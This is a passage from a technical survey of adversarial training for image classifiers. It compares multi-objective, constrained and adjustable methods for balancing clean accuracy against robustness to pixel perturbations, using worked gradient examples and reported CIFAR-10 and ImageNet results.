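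In the more direct experiment behind RAAT, Wang and colleagues reduced the attack to 0.8/255 or to zero, either on correctly classified images that a 0.8/255 attack could make the model misclassify or on all the other correctly classified images. Weakening the attack on the vulnerable images hardly changed robust accuracy, and using the 0.8/255 attack on them gave better clean accuracy than using no attack. Weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robustness. This counts against the idea that the images closest to the decision boundary are the most important for robustness.

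However, the two groups probably differ greatly in size. The similar baseline described earlier classified only 11.5% of test images correctly when clean but incorrectly at 2/255. Images that fail at 0.8/255 must be fewer still, perhaps 5%. Changing the training of such a small group might have little effect, whatever kind of images it contained.

The MART experiment avoided this problem by comparing groups of equal size. Leaving misclassified images unattacked did reduce robustness sharply, but a weak attack on them worked almost as well as the full one. In both experiments, hard images did not need the strongest attack. The results differ on whether such images need any attack at all, possibly because the MART experiment studied images that the network got wrong and the other studied images that it only just got right.

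A cleaner ablation would weaken the attack on the images nearest the boundary in one run, and on an equal number of random images in another. If both runs gained the same clean accuracy and lost the same robustness, the benefit would come from a weaker average attack, which a lower ε or β provides more simply. Choosing the attack image by image would be justified only if the runs differed. For RAAT, both runs should also keep the consistency term, since that term alone could explain most of its gain.

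## Training for accuracy and robustness as two objectives

The methods described so far combine accuracy and robustness into a single loss. TRADES, for example, uses a weighted sum whose weight β must be set before training. Multi-objective training keeps the clean and adversarial losses separate and uses them to choose each update, to limit one of the losses, or to rank whole networks.

### Dominance and weighted sums

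One model dominates another if neither of its losses is higher and at least one is lower. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it, and all such models form the Pareto front. The same definitions apply to accuracies with the direction reversed. In the TRADES sweep with a million generated images, the model trained with β = 5 dominates the one trained with β = 8 because its clean and robust accuracy are both higher.

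Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that adding up losses makes sense only when the objectives do not compete. That is too strong. The model with the lowest weighted sum is always Pareto optimal, provided both weights are positive. The problem is that some Pareto-optimal models do not have the lowest sum for any choice of weights. Suppose only three models are possible:

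| Model | Clean loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.45 | 1.70 |
| C | 0.60 | 1.20 |

None of A, B and C dominates another, but the losses of A and C average 0.40 and 1.60, both lower than B's. For any weights, at least one of A and C therefore has a lower weighted sum than B, so sweeping the weight will never find B. This happens wherever the front is non-convex, meaning it has a dent.

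For classifiers, the dent may not matter much. Suppose a fourth network outputs the average of A's and C's class probabilities. Cross-entropy is convex, so this network's loss on any image is at most the average of A's and C's losses. The same holds under attack, because no single change to the image can raise either network's loss above its own worst case. The fourth network's losses are therefore at most 0.40 and 1.60, so it dominates B. If a network is flexible enough to imitate the average of any two others, its front has no dents for a weighted sum to miss. Real networks have a fixed size and training finds only local solutions, so dents remain possible, but it would take experiments to show that they occur.

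### Why stationarity is not enough

Training cannot check a network against every other network, so gradient methods rely on a local condition. Write g for the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the weights, and h for the gradient of the adversarial loss. A network is Pareto stationary if

w·g + (1 − w)·h = 0 for some w between 0 and 1.

A network is Pareto-stationary when the gradients of the accuracy and robustness losses point in exactly opposite directions, or when at least one of them is zero. No small step then lowers both losses to first order. Every Pareto-optimal network is Pareto-stationary, but not every Pareto-stationary network is Pareto-optimal.

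Suppose every unit in a network's last hidden layer has shut down and outputs zero for all images, clean or attacked. The network gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 10%, so the clean and adversarial losses are both ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Both gradients are zero, so the network is Pareto stationary even though it does no better than guessing.

A Pareto-optimal network can still be useless in practice. For example, a standard model with the lowest possible clean loss is on the Pareto front but has almost no robust accuracy. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same points about multi-objective training in general, and adds that the relative size of the gradients influences which trade-off a method reaches.

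### Finding a step that lowers both losses

A network with only two weights might have the clean gradient g = (1, 0) and the adversarial gradient h = (−2, 3.464). The adversarial gradient is four times as long as the clean one, and the angle between them is 120°, so their cosine similarity is −0.5. Gradient descent subtracts sd from the weights, where d is the update vector and s is a small step size. To first order, this lowers the clean loss by s(g·d) and the adversarial loss by s(h·d).

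Adding the clean-loss gradient g and the adversarial-loss gradient h gives d = (−1, 3.464). Since g·d = −1 and h·d = 14, a small step along −d lowers the adversarial loss quickly but raises the clean loss. The two gradients conflict, which *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines as having a negative cosine similarity.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the two gradients:

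minimise ‖w·g + (1 − w)·h‖² over w between 0 and 1.

Sener and Koltun give the solution for two losses as

w = (h − g)·h / ‖g − h‖²,

with any value below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearer limit. If the shortest vector is zero, the network is Pareto stationary. Otherwise, stepping against it lowers both losses. In the example, h − g = (−3, 3.464), so w = 18/21 ≈ 0.857 and d ≈ (0.571, 0.495). Both losses fall at the same rate, 0.571.

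Multiplying the adversarial loss by ten would favour that loss in a weighted sum, but in MGDA it favours the clean loss. With this change, h becomes (−20, 34.64) and the update becomes about (0.731, 0.443). The clean loss then falls at a rate of 0.731, while the adversarial loss, measured in its original units, falls at only 0.073. MGDA also doesn't let the user choose an operating point directly. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that it can converge to any point on the Pareto set without explicit control.

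PCGrad, the method of Yu and colleagues, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If g·h is negative, it computes

g′ = g − (g·h / ‖h‖²)·h and h′ = h − (g·h / ‖g‖²)·g,

and uses g′ + h′ as the update. If the gradients do not conflict, it adds them as usual. In the example, g′ = (0.75, 0.433) is at right angles to h, and h′ = (0, 3.464) is at right angles to g. Their sum is (0.75, 3.897), which lowers the clean loss at a rate of 0.75 and the adversarial loss at a rate of 12.

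Yu and colleagues do not consider conflict harmful in itself, since a small enough step along the summed gradient still lowers the total loss. They expect harm when conflict coincides with gradients of very different lengths and with sharp curvature, so that a step gains less on one loss and damages the other more than the gradients predict. They proved that one PCGrad step then reaches a lower total loss than an ordinary step, if the step size is large enough. One of their conditions requires the quantity

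(1 − cos²)·‖g − h‖² / ‖g + h‖²

to be at most 1, where cos is the cosine similarity. In the example it is 0.75 × 21/13 ≈ 1.21, so the theorem does not promise any advantage. With the same lengths and a cosine of −0.9, it would be about 0.47.

For convex losses, Yu and colleagues also proved that PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the unweighted sum of the losses or to a point where their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. PCGrad therefore optimises the same objective as training on an equally weighted sum, although it may converge faster. Their experiments covered multi-task image classification, scene understanding and reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial training.

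### Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training

*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (CA-AT; Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea directly to clean and adversarial gradients. It sets a target γ, usually 0.8 or 0.9, for the cosine similarity between the update and the clean gradient, which is stricter than only avoiding conflict. According to *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (2024), an earlier method, Gradient Vaccine, also changed gradients whose cosine was already positive.

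Let κ be the cosine similarity between g and h. The CA-AT update is

h + k·g if κ ≤ γ, and g alone if κ > γ,

where k = ‖h‖·(γ√(1 − κ²) − κ√(1 − γ²)) / (‖g‖√(1 − γ²)).

This adds just enough of the clean gradient to turn the adversarial gradient to the target angle. In the example, with γ = 0.8, k is 4 × (0.693 + 0.3)/0.6 ≈ 6.62 and the update is about (4.619, 3.464). Its cosine similarity with g is the target, 0.8.

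All these methods produce a weighted sum of g and h at each step and differ only in the weights. The table gives the weight of the clean gradient relative to the adversarial one, and how fast each loss falls.

| Method | Relative weight of clean gradient | Update | Fall in clean loss | Fall in adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | (−1, 3.464) | −1 | 14 |
| PCGrad | 2.67 | (0.75, 3.897) | 0.75 | 12 |
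| MGDA | 6 | (0.571, 0.495) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CA-AT, γ = 0.8 | 6.62 | (4.619, 3.464) | 4.62 | 2.76 |
| CA-AT, γ = 0.9 | 9.15 | (7.152, 3.464) | 7.15 | −2.30 |

Negative numbers mean the loss rises. In this example, any fixed weight between 2 and 8 would lower both losses. A method that adapts its weights can therefore help only if the right weight changes a lot between batches or during training.

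The last row shows that CA-AT does not always resolve the conflict. The adversarial loss falls only if κ is above −√(1 − γ²). With κ = −0.5, this condition fails once γ exceeds about 0.866, because the update is then more than 90° from the adversarial gradient. At γ = 0.9, a setting that Xue and colleagues use, CA-AT sacrifices robustness for clean accuracy, which is the reverse of the problem with the plain sum.

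When the gradients are exactly opposed, κ = −1 and k equals ‖h‖/‖g‖, so CA-AT's update, h + k·g, is zero. This contradicts Xue and colleagues' argument that CA-AT keeps moving where a plain sum of equal and opposite gradients would be zero.

The other oddity is a jump at κ = γ. Just below the target γ, k is close to zero and the update is almost purely the adversarial gradient, while just above it CA-AT uses only the clean gradient. Xue and colleagues justify this by giving clean accuracy priority when the gradients conflict little, and the clean-gradient step does lower both losses to first order. However, the two gradients also agree closely when the attack has barely changed the network's predictions. If the training attack is failing for a reason other than real robustness, CA-AT will train only on clean images.

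### What lower conflict means

Xue and colleagues measure conflict by

μ = ‖g‖·‖h‖·(1 − κ),

which is 1 × 4 × 1.5 = 6 in the example. They proved an upper limit on μ that grows with the square of the attack budget. For a small change δ to the image, the adversarial gradient is roughly g + Hδ, where the matrix H describes how the clean gradient changes with each pixel. It follows that

μ ≈ ½·[‖Hδ‖² − (‖g‖ − ‖h‖)²] ≤ ½·m·‖δ‖²,

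where m is the largest eigenvalue of HᵀH. If an attacker may change each of d pixel values by up to ε, ‖δ‖² is at most d·ε², so a small budget leaves little room for conflict. The theorem does not prove that a large budget must cause conflict, and m itself depends on the network's weights.

An experiment in a preprint by Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) supports the predicted growth in a simple case. They trained a linear classifier to separate handwritten 1s from 2s, a task for which a formula gives the worst attack exactly. As the attack budget rose from 0.05 to 0.3, μ grew almost in proportion to the square of the budget, and clean and robust accuracy both fell. This does not show that conflict caused the fall, since a larger budget also makes the task harder.

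CA-AT lowered μ on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But μ depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as the angle between them. Halving both gradients divides μ by four even if the angle stays at 120°, so a network that simply fits its training images better will have a lower μ.

The stop-gradient experiment by Waseda and colleagues is a better test of whether gradient conflict causes the accuracy cost. The stop-gradient operation removed most of the conflict in a ResNet-18, but on its own improved neither clean nor robust accuracy.

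### CA-AT's experiments

The published version, which Xue and colleagues presented at the British Machine Vision Conference in November 2025, has the same main results table as the preprint. It compares CA-AT at γ = 0.8 with equal weights on the clean and adversarial losses. Both methods trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. These are the results at the same budget:

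| Network and method | Clean | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, equal weights | 82.39% | 47.03% | 39.96% |
| ResNet-18, CA-AT | 86.59% | 74.42% | 63.01% |
| ResNet-34, equal weights | 83.05% | 59.73% | 44.17% |
| ResNet-34, CA-AT | 87.53% | 80.98% | 72.85% |

The preprint reports only 35.17% accuracy under AutoAttack for the ResNet-18, so the extraordinary 27-point gain under PGD is a warning sign rather than a measure of robustness. At γ = 0.9, clean accuracy is 90.09% and AutoAttack accuracy is 24.72%. Friendly adversarial training beats CA-AT at γ = 0.8 by 1.4 points in clean accuracy and 8.7 points under AutoAttack. The two training recipes differ, but probably not by enough to explain so large a gap in robustness.

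The gain in clean accuracy looks more dependable, because it is similar in two of the preprint's tables, at 4.2 and 4.9 points. The second table reports clean accuracies of 81.17% for CA-AT and 76.27% for equal weights, about five or six points lower than the first table for the same ResNet-18 settings. In the second table, a ResNet-18 trained only on clean images reached 88.24%, whereas standard CIFAR-10 models usually exceed 93%, so the training recipe was weak.

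Xue and colleagues compared whole fronts, not just single models. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they trained equal-budget weighted-sum models with adversarial weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and CA-AT models with six targets from 0.7 to 1. Most CA-AT points had higher clean and robust accuracy than the nearby weighted-sum points. This also held when TRADES supplied the adversarial loss. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100.

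In the two-weight example, CA-AT gives the clean gradient 6.62 times the weight of the adversarial one, which corresponds to an adversarial weight of 0.13. The sweep has no point between 0 and 0.25, so it does not test fixed weights near this value. A finer sweep, with every model evaluated under AutoAttack, would show whether CA-AT reaches operating points that a fixed weight cannot.

CA-AT also did better when adversarially pretrained transformers were fine-tuned with adapters, small trainable modules inside an otherwise frozen network. The improvement was largest for a Swin transformer classifying bird species and dog breeds, and smaller for a plain vision transformer. Each method's front has only three points, and one of CA-AT's, γ = 1, is effectively standard training.

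### Putting a limit on the clean loss

An operator often knows how much clean performance a system must keep. Constrained training turns that requirement into a limit and makes the network as robust as possible within it. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, solve

minimise the average adversarial loss, subject to average clean loss ≤ ρ.

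They convert this into a contest between the network's weights θ and a multiplier ν:

max over ν ≥ 0 of min over θ of [ adversarial loss + ν·(clean loss − ρ) ]

Training alternates between updating the network on the adversarial loss plus ν times the clean loss and changing the multiplier ν in proportion to the clean loss minus its limit, ρ. With ρ = 0.8 and a multiplier step size of 0.1, a clean loss of 1.0 raises ν by 0.02, and a clean loss of 0.6 lowers it by 0.02, though never below zero.

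Early in training, the clean loss is above the limit, so ν rises and training prioritises performance on clean images. Once the clean loss meets the limit, ν falls and training prioritises robustness. This produces a schedule automatically, somewhat like the one that Ngnawé and colleagues imposed by gradually raising the attack budget.

Robey and colleagues proved that, with enough data, a solution of the min-max problem also nearly meets the limit on new images. With a fixed penalty, a comparable guarantee covers only the weighted total of the two losses. The proof assumes that the network can approximate the average of any two others, the same property that makes the Pareto front convex. It also assumes that training finds the best weights for each ν, which nobody can verify for a deep network.

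Their algorithm, DALE, also changes the attack. It adds random noise to each gradient step, so training uses a range of damaging changes to the input, not only the worst one it finds. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a 20-step PGD attack. The last four rows use DALE's attack but keep ν fixed throughout training.

| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
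| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed ν = 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Fixed ν = 0.2 | 86.8% | 49.3% |
| Fixed ν = 0.5 | 86.5% | 46.8% |
| Fixed ν = 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

The results only partly support Robey and colleagues' conclusion that DALE's robustness depends on adjusting ν during training. A fixed ν of 0.1 or 0.2 dominates DALE at ρ = 0.5. Compared with DALE at ρ = 0.8, a fixed ν of 0.1 has 1.4 points more clean accuracy and 0.6 points less robust accuracy, so its average accuracy is better unless attackers alter more than 70% of inputs. Only the constrained version exceeded 50% robust accuracy, but the sweep of fixed values stopped at 0.1 while robustness was still rising as ν fell, so values of 0.05 or 0.02 might have closed the gap.

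Most of the improvement over TRADES must therefore come from DALE's attack or its combination of losses. The limit also applies to loss rather than accuracy, so an operator who needs 85% clean accuracy still has to find the right ρ by trial and error.

Zhao and Kronqvist (2024) use constraints more literally in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*. They start from a trained network and a small set of adversarial examples, then look for the smallest change to the weights that classifies all those examples correctly without raising the training loss. If no such change exists, they allow the loss to rise slightly. Because the full problem is too large to solve directly, they replace it with a series of simpler problems with linear constraints. They report much better robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with little change in clean accuracy.

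Zhao and Kronqvist also proved that a finite set of adversarial examples would be enough to protect every correctly classified training image. The proof surrounds each example with a small region where the classification is guaranteed to be correct, then covers all the perturbations the attacker is allowed with such regions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so this would take an enormous number of regions, and the theorem therefore gives little indication of what a small set can achieve.

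### Constraining a pretrained image encoder

Constraints suit pretrained image encoders particularly well. An encoder such as CLIP converts a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other systems use for classification, search or answering questions about images. If fine-tuning for robustness changes the embeddings of ordinary pictures too much, all those systems can fail.

An existing method, FARE, trains an encoder so that the embedding of an attacked picture stays close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. It needs no labels. LORE adds a limit on how far the clean embedding may move. As Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, define it, training minimises

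the average of [ max over δ within ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² ]

subject to ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ·‖f₀(x)‖² for almost every picture x,

where f₀ is the original encoder and f the new one. Robey and colleagues limited an average over all images, whereas LORE limits each image separately. A small extra network reads the original embedding and outputs a multiplier for that image, and a single shared multiplier did much worse.

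CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of short texts such as "a photo of a dog", so it can classify images from datasets it was not trained on. Khodabandeh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and averaged its accuracy over 13 other datasets. They measured robust accuracy with two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, using the same perturbation budget as in training. The original CLIP had 64.0% clean accuracy and no robustness.

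| Budget | FARE, clean / robust | LORE, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0% / 35.6% | 60.5% / 38.7% |
| 2/255 | 54.1% / 26.7% | 57.0% / 29.6% |
| 4/255 | 44.7% / 18.2% | 50.2% / 22.5% |

LORE had higher clean accuracy than FARE at every training budget, and the gap grew with the budget. The largest difference was on DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. With the smallest DINOv2 model and a training budget of 8/255, LORE had 75.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 13.7% robust accuracy at that budget, compared with 55.1% and 8.13% for FARE. With the same model and a budget of 4/255, LORE's clean accuracy was 8.1 points higher than FARE's, but its robust accuracy was 0.4 points lower.

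FARE has no setting that protects clean embeddings directly, so a fairer comparison uses FARE with a fixed penalty on their movement. Khodabandeh and colleagues trained such models with several penalty weights and compared them with ten LORE models with different values of ρ. LORE's Pareto front was better throughout. This is stronger evidence for constraints than DALE's results, although the improvement may come more from the individual multipliers than from the limit itself. LORE can also make several weight updates for each attack it computes, in which case it gets more training than the penalised FARE models in the same number of epochs.

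The limit formally guarantees only a loose bound, that the cosine similarity between a picture's embedding and any text embedding changes by at most 2√ρ. With ρ = 0.1, one of the values in the experiments, that allows a change of 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1, which could easily alter the predicted class. In the experiments, however, the limit prevents the encoder from losing what it learned in pretraining, whereas FARE's clean accuracy drops sharply in the first stage of training at large budgets.

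### Several kinds of attack at once

An attacker may also rotate a picture or shift parts of it slightly, and training for robustness to one kind of change can reduce robustness to another. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) measured the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models against PGD, small local displacements of pixels, and rotations and shifts of the whole image, averaging over several strengths of each attack. Training against PGD raised average accuracy under local displacements from 9.34% to 72.29% but lowered it under rotations and shifts from 57.28% to 18.94%.

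Training can use the average loss over all attacks or, for each image, the loss from the most damaging attack. Averaging works badly if one attack is much stronger than the rest. Training on the worst attack has a similar weakness, and Sun and colleagues proved that its solution is also a stationary point of some weighted sum of the losses, with weights that are not set by whoever trains the model.

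The paper's alternative, Pareto adversarial training, recalculates the weights for every batch. It chooses weights aᵢ to make the weighted losses aᵢLᵢ as equal as possible, while the three adversarial terms add up to a chosen total r. For example, if the clean loss were 0.5, the adversarial losses 1, 2 and 2, and r 0.75, the weights would be 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, making each term 0.25. A higher r gives the adversarial losses more weight. The method is a weighted sum with automatically chosen weights. Despite its name, it does not check for Pareto dominance or look for a step that lowers every loss.

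The benefit was largest when the PGD attack in training was very strong, at 16/255:

| Training | Clean | PGD | Local displacement | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of losses | 56.39% | 64.11% | 82.45% | 51.36% |
| Pareto, r = 3.7 | 79.69% | 58.70% | 77.62% | 67.56% |
| Pareto, r = 4.2 | 61.53% | 65.19% | 82.38% | 52.04% |

At r = 4.2, the method nearly dominates the average, beating it on three measures and trailing by 0.07 points on the fourth. At r = 3.7, its clean accuracy is 23 points higher and it is much more robust to rotations, but it scores about five points lower on each of the other attacks. Sun and colleagues summarise robustness by adding up the three scores, which gives 203.88 and 197.92. These sums leave out the more important difference in clean accuracy. With a milder PGD attack, the method gained only 0.5 to 2 points on each kind of robustness.

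The comparison averages the losses with equal weights. Reducing the weight of the overly strong PGD loss by hand might have achieved a similar result, but with four losses, trying five values for each of the three free weights would take 125 training runs. Automatic weights are therefore easier to justify here than with a single attack.

### Searching with a population of networks

Instead of changing how one network trains, one can train many networks together and let the better ones replace the worse. Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, applied this to TRADES. Their method, MO-PBT, trains 32 networks with different settings and repeats these steps every two epochs:

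1. Measure clean and robust accuracy for every network on a validation set.
2. Put all the networks that no other network dominates in the top group. Remove them, find the next undominated group, and continue until every network has a place.
3. Within each group, give priority to networks whose accuracies are far from those already ranked, so that the population covers the whole front.
4. Replace each network in the bottom quarter with a copy of one from the top quarter, including its weights, and slightly change the copy's settings.

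The settings were β and four numbers that control how strongly training distorts the images. Because copies inherit weights but not exact settings, β can change several times during one network's training.

Dushatskiy and colleagues compared methods by hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between the front and a fixed poor reference point. Suppose three models have clean and robust accuracies of 91% and 27%, 87% and 45%, and 82% and 51%, and the reference point is 80% and 20%. The area is 2 × 31 + 5 × 25 + 4 × 7 = 215. Without the middle model it falls to 125, so hypervolume is larger when the front has good models along its whole length. It also depends on the choice of reference point.

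On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, MO-PBT reached a larger hypervolume than random search, a leading multi-objective search method, and versions that combined the two accuracies into one score. The single-score versions tended to produce networks clustered in one part of the front. Larger populations did better, up to the maximum of 64 networks.

These experiments used a small WideResNet without generated images. Elaborate image distortions stopped helping once Wang and colleagues added generated images, so tuning four of the five settings in this search may help little with a stronger training recipe. The fifth, β, is easy to sweep without a population.

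### The cost compared with sweeping β

Computing separate gradients adds less time in adversarial training than in most multi-task learning. Sener and Koltun warn that computing a gradient for each task roughly multiplies training time by the number of tasks. But a ten-step attack already needs ten forward and backward passes per image, and a loss with clean and attacked images needs two more, whether or not the gradients are kept separate. Keeping them separate mainly takes extra memory, for a second gradient as large as the network. This may be why Xue and colleagues write that CA-AT adds no training time or computation, but recommend using it with adapters rather than full fine-tuning for large models.

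The number of runs adds more compute. Sweeping β takes three or four runs, as does sweeping γ in CA-AT. MGDA and PCGrad need only one run, but the user cannot choose where on the Pareto front the network ends up. MO-PBT uses the compute of 32 runs, so a fair baseline is 32 TRADES models with sensible distortions and different values of β, several of them with repeated seeds. Random search over all five settings is a weaker baseline.

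A constraint can be worth using when the limit has a meaning outside training, as it does for an encoder whose embeddings other systems already use. LORE needed only two epochs on ImageNet, so trying several values of ρ is also practical. For a classifier trained from scratch, the limit on clean loss is one more number to tune, and DALE's results suggest that a few fixed weights work nearly as well.

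One extra run can show whether an adaptive method does more than reweight the losses. A researcher could record the weights on the clean and adversarial gradients at every step of CA-AT training, train a second network with those weights fixed at their averages, and test both networks under AutoAttack. If they perform equally well, the method has found a good weight, which a sweep could also have found. If the adaptive network is better, a third run using the recorded average for each epoch would separate the effect of changing the weights between epochs from the effect of adjusting them to individual batches.

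## Building one network with an adjustable balance

Sweeping β in TRADES takes a full training run for each operating point. An adjustable network has a setting that the operator can change after training to trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, so one run covers the whole range. The setting can be an extra input, noise added to the weights, or a small set of parameters that the operator swaps.

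### Making the trade-off weight an input

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (OAT), gave the network a second input besides the image. This input is λ, the share of the training loss that comes from attacked images:

(1 − λ) · CE(p(x, λ), y) + λ · CE(p(x′, λ), y)

Here p(x, λ) is the network's prediction for image x at setting λ, and x′ is the image after an attack on the network at the same setting. Ordinary adversarial training fixes λ in advance, whereas OAT draws a new value for each training image from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, so the network learns to behave at each setting like a model trained with λ fixed at that value.

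The setting λ takes effect through extra conditioning layers, in which two small networks convert it into a scale a and an offset b for each channel of a layer. A value h in that channel becomes a·h + b. For example, if a channel detects a fragile texture, the small networks can keep its scale near 1 at λ = 0 and reduce it to nearly 0 at λ = 1.

The first version failed because changing λ had almost no effect. On the SVHN house numbers, robust accuracy stayed between 61.81% and 62.62% and clean accuracy stayed below 94% as λ moved from 0.1 to 1. Wang and colleagues attributed this to sharing batch normalisation between clean and attacked images, which AR-AT also avoids. In networks trained separately at each λ, the stored means and variances at λ = 0 were far from those at λ = 0.1, while those at all positive values of λ largely overlapped.

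A single network with one set of normalisation layers for λ = 0 and another for all positive values could be adjusted from 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy to 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was measured with a seven-step PGD attack at 8/255. The network roughly matched models trained for one setting each, even at values of λ it had not seen in training, such as 0.15 and 0.7. Shared normalisation also worked when λ = 0 was left out of training, but the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 91.5% instead of 93.1%.

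The conditioning layers add only about 1.7% to the computation for a ResNet-34, but they add much more to its memory use. In *FLOAT*, Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues put the network's size at 31.4 MB with the layers and 21.28 MB without, at one byte per weight. By their formula, conditioning a layer with C channels takes about 4C² extra weights, or roughly a million for 512 channels.

### Adding noise to the weights

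FLOAT avoids the conditioning layers by changing the weights directly. For each layer, it uses

θ + λ · a · η,

where θ is the layer's weights, η is random noise with the same standard deviation as those weights, and a is a noise level that the layer learns. In training, λ is only ever 0 or 1. Half of each batch stays clean and passes through the original weights, and the other half consists of attacked images, which pass through the noisy weights. Each half has its own normalisation layers. After training, the operator can set the noise anywhere between zero and full strength.

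On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 without noise had 94.83% clean accuracy and 22.52% robust accuracy under seven-step PGD. With full noise, these figures were 89.1% and 56.71%. Accuracy does not change smoothly between the two settings, because the network must use either the normalisation layers for clean images or those for attacked images. At a noise setting of 0.2, switching from the attacked-image layers to the clean-image layers raised clean accuracy by 4.76 points and lowered robust accuracy by 15.9 points, averaged over five datasets. This switch improves average accuracy only if attackers alter fewer than 23% of inputs.

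Kundu and colleagues found that FLOAT trained up to 1.43 times as fast per epoch as OAT, and up to 1.37 times as fast as ordinary adversarial training. The speedup over ordinary adversarial training probably arises because FLOAT generates adversarial examples for only half of each batch. The lack of conditioning layers cannot explain it, since ordinary adversarial training has none either.

They also found that the choice of λ values used to train OAT changed its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 22 points, whereas Wang and colleagues had seen almost no difference between two sets of values on SVHN. Some of the large changes occurred at λ = 0, where they matter less because an operator has already chosen to give up robustness.

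The evidence for robustness is limited in both cases. Wang and colleagues tested only against PGD and related gradient attacks. Kundu and colleagues ran a version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, and FLOAT beat ordinary adversarial training under it, but their main results also come from PGD.

### Separate parameters matter more than separate statistics

A batch normalisation layer standardises its inputs, then multiplies them by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Giving clean and attacked images separate layers duplicates both the standardisation and the learned scale and offset. In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2023) tested which part matters by training ResNet-50s on clean and attacked ImageNet images together.

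When clean and attacked images shared the normalisation statistics, scales and offsets, robust accuracy fell to almost zero by the end of training. When they shared only the statistics, it was about 34%, matching the result for fully separate layers. Layer normalisation and group normalisation process each image on its own, so they have no batch statistics to mix. Networks using them also lost robustness when clean and attacked images shared all parameters, and recovered it with separate scales and offsets.

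This weakens Wang and colleagues' explanation but does not fully replace it. OAT's conditioning layers already provide a separate scale and offset for each λ, yet OAT still failed with shared batch normalisation. In the shared-statistics experiment, Rebuffi and colleagues also normalised the attacked images during training with accumulated averages instead of those of the current batch, which may have helped. The results for layer and group normalisation do not have this complication, and they suggest a way to adapt AR-AT, which relies on separate batch normalisation, to vision transformers.

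### Switching modes with one token

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. It usually adds one learned classification token, which interacts with the patch tokens in every layer. Rebuffi and colleagues trained two versions of this token, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shared all the other weights. The second token adds 768 parameters to a network of 86 million.

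Training used a two-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and testing used a 40-step attack with the same limit. Clean images made up 40% of the training loss for the two-token network in the table.

| ImageNet model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Clean and attacked images, one token | 82.37% | 0% |
| Two tokens, clean mode | 83.76% | 0.02% |
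| Two tokens, robust mode | 78.25% | 52.19% |

Clean mode is more accurate than the standard model, because training on attacked images acts as a regulariser for the shared weights. Robust mode is four points less robust than a network trained only on attacked images. Reducing clean images' share of the loss from 40% to 20% nearly closes that gap, with 55.46% robust accuracy in robust mode and 83.19% clean accuracy in clean mode. Under a stronger test that includes AutoAttack, robust mode scores 53.24%, compared with 54.15% for the network trained only on attacked images.

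Rebuffi and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for why so few parameters are enough. Training takes fairly little compute, about four times as much as standard training, because each image needs two passes for the attack plus one each for the clean and attacked versions. Training with a five-step attack raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points.

### Adapters on a frozen transformer

Li and Xu's TORA-ViT, introduced in *Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy of Vision Transformers*, keeps a pretrained transformer's weights fixed and adds two small trainable modules, called adapters, to each block. One adapter learns from clean images and the other from attacked images. A fusion module gives each adapter an attention score by comparing its output with the original block's output. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one and vary across the image. Scores of 1 and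 0, for example, become weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

The adapters first train in alternation for six epochs, each on its own task. They then stay fixed for three epochs while the fusion module trains on a weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses, with weight λ on the adversarial loss. Because λ is set during training, the operator cannot change it while the system is running. Changing the balance means training another fusion module, although this could presumably reuse the adapters and repeat only the last three epochs.

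| λ | Clean | One-step attack | Five-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 48.4% | 23.3% |
| 0.5 | 83.7% | 54.7% | 38.0% |
| 0.9 | 80.3% | 74.2% | 57.5% |

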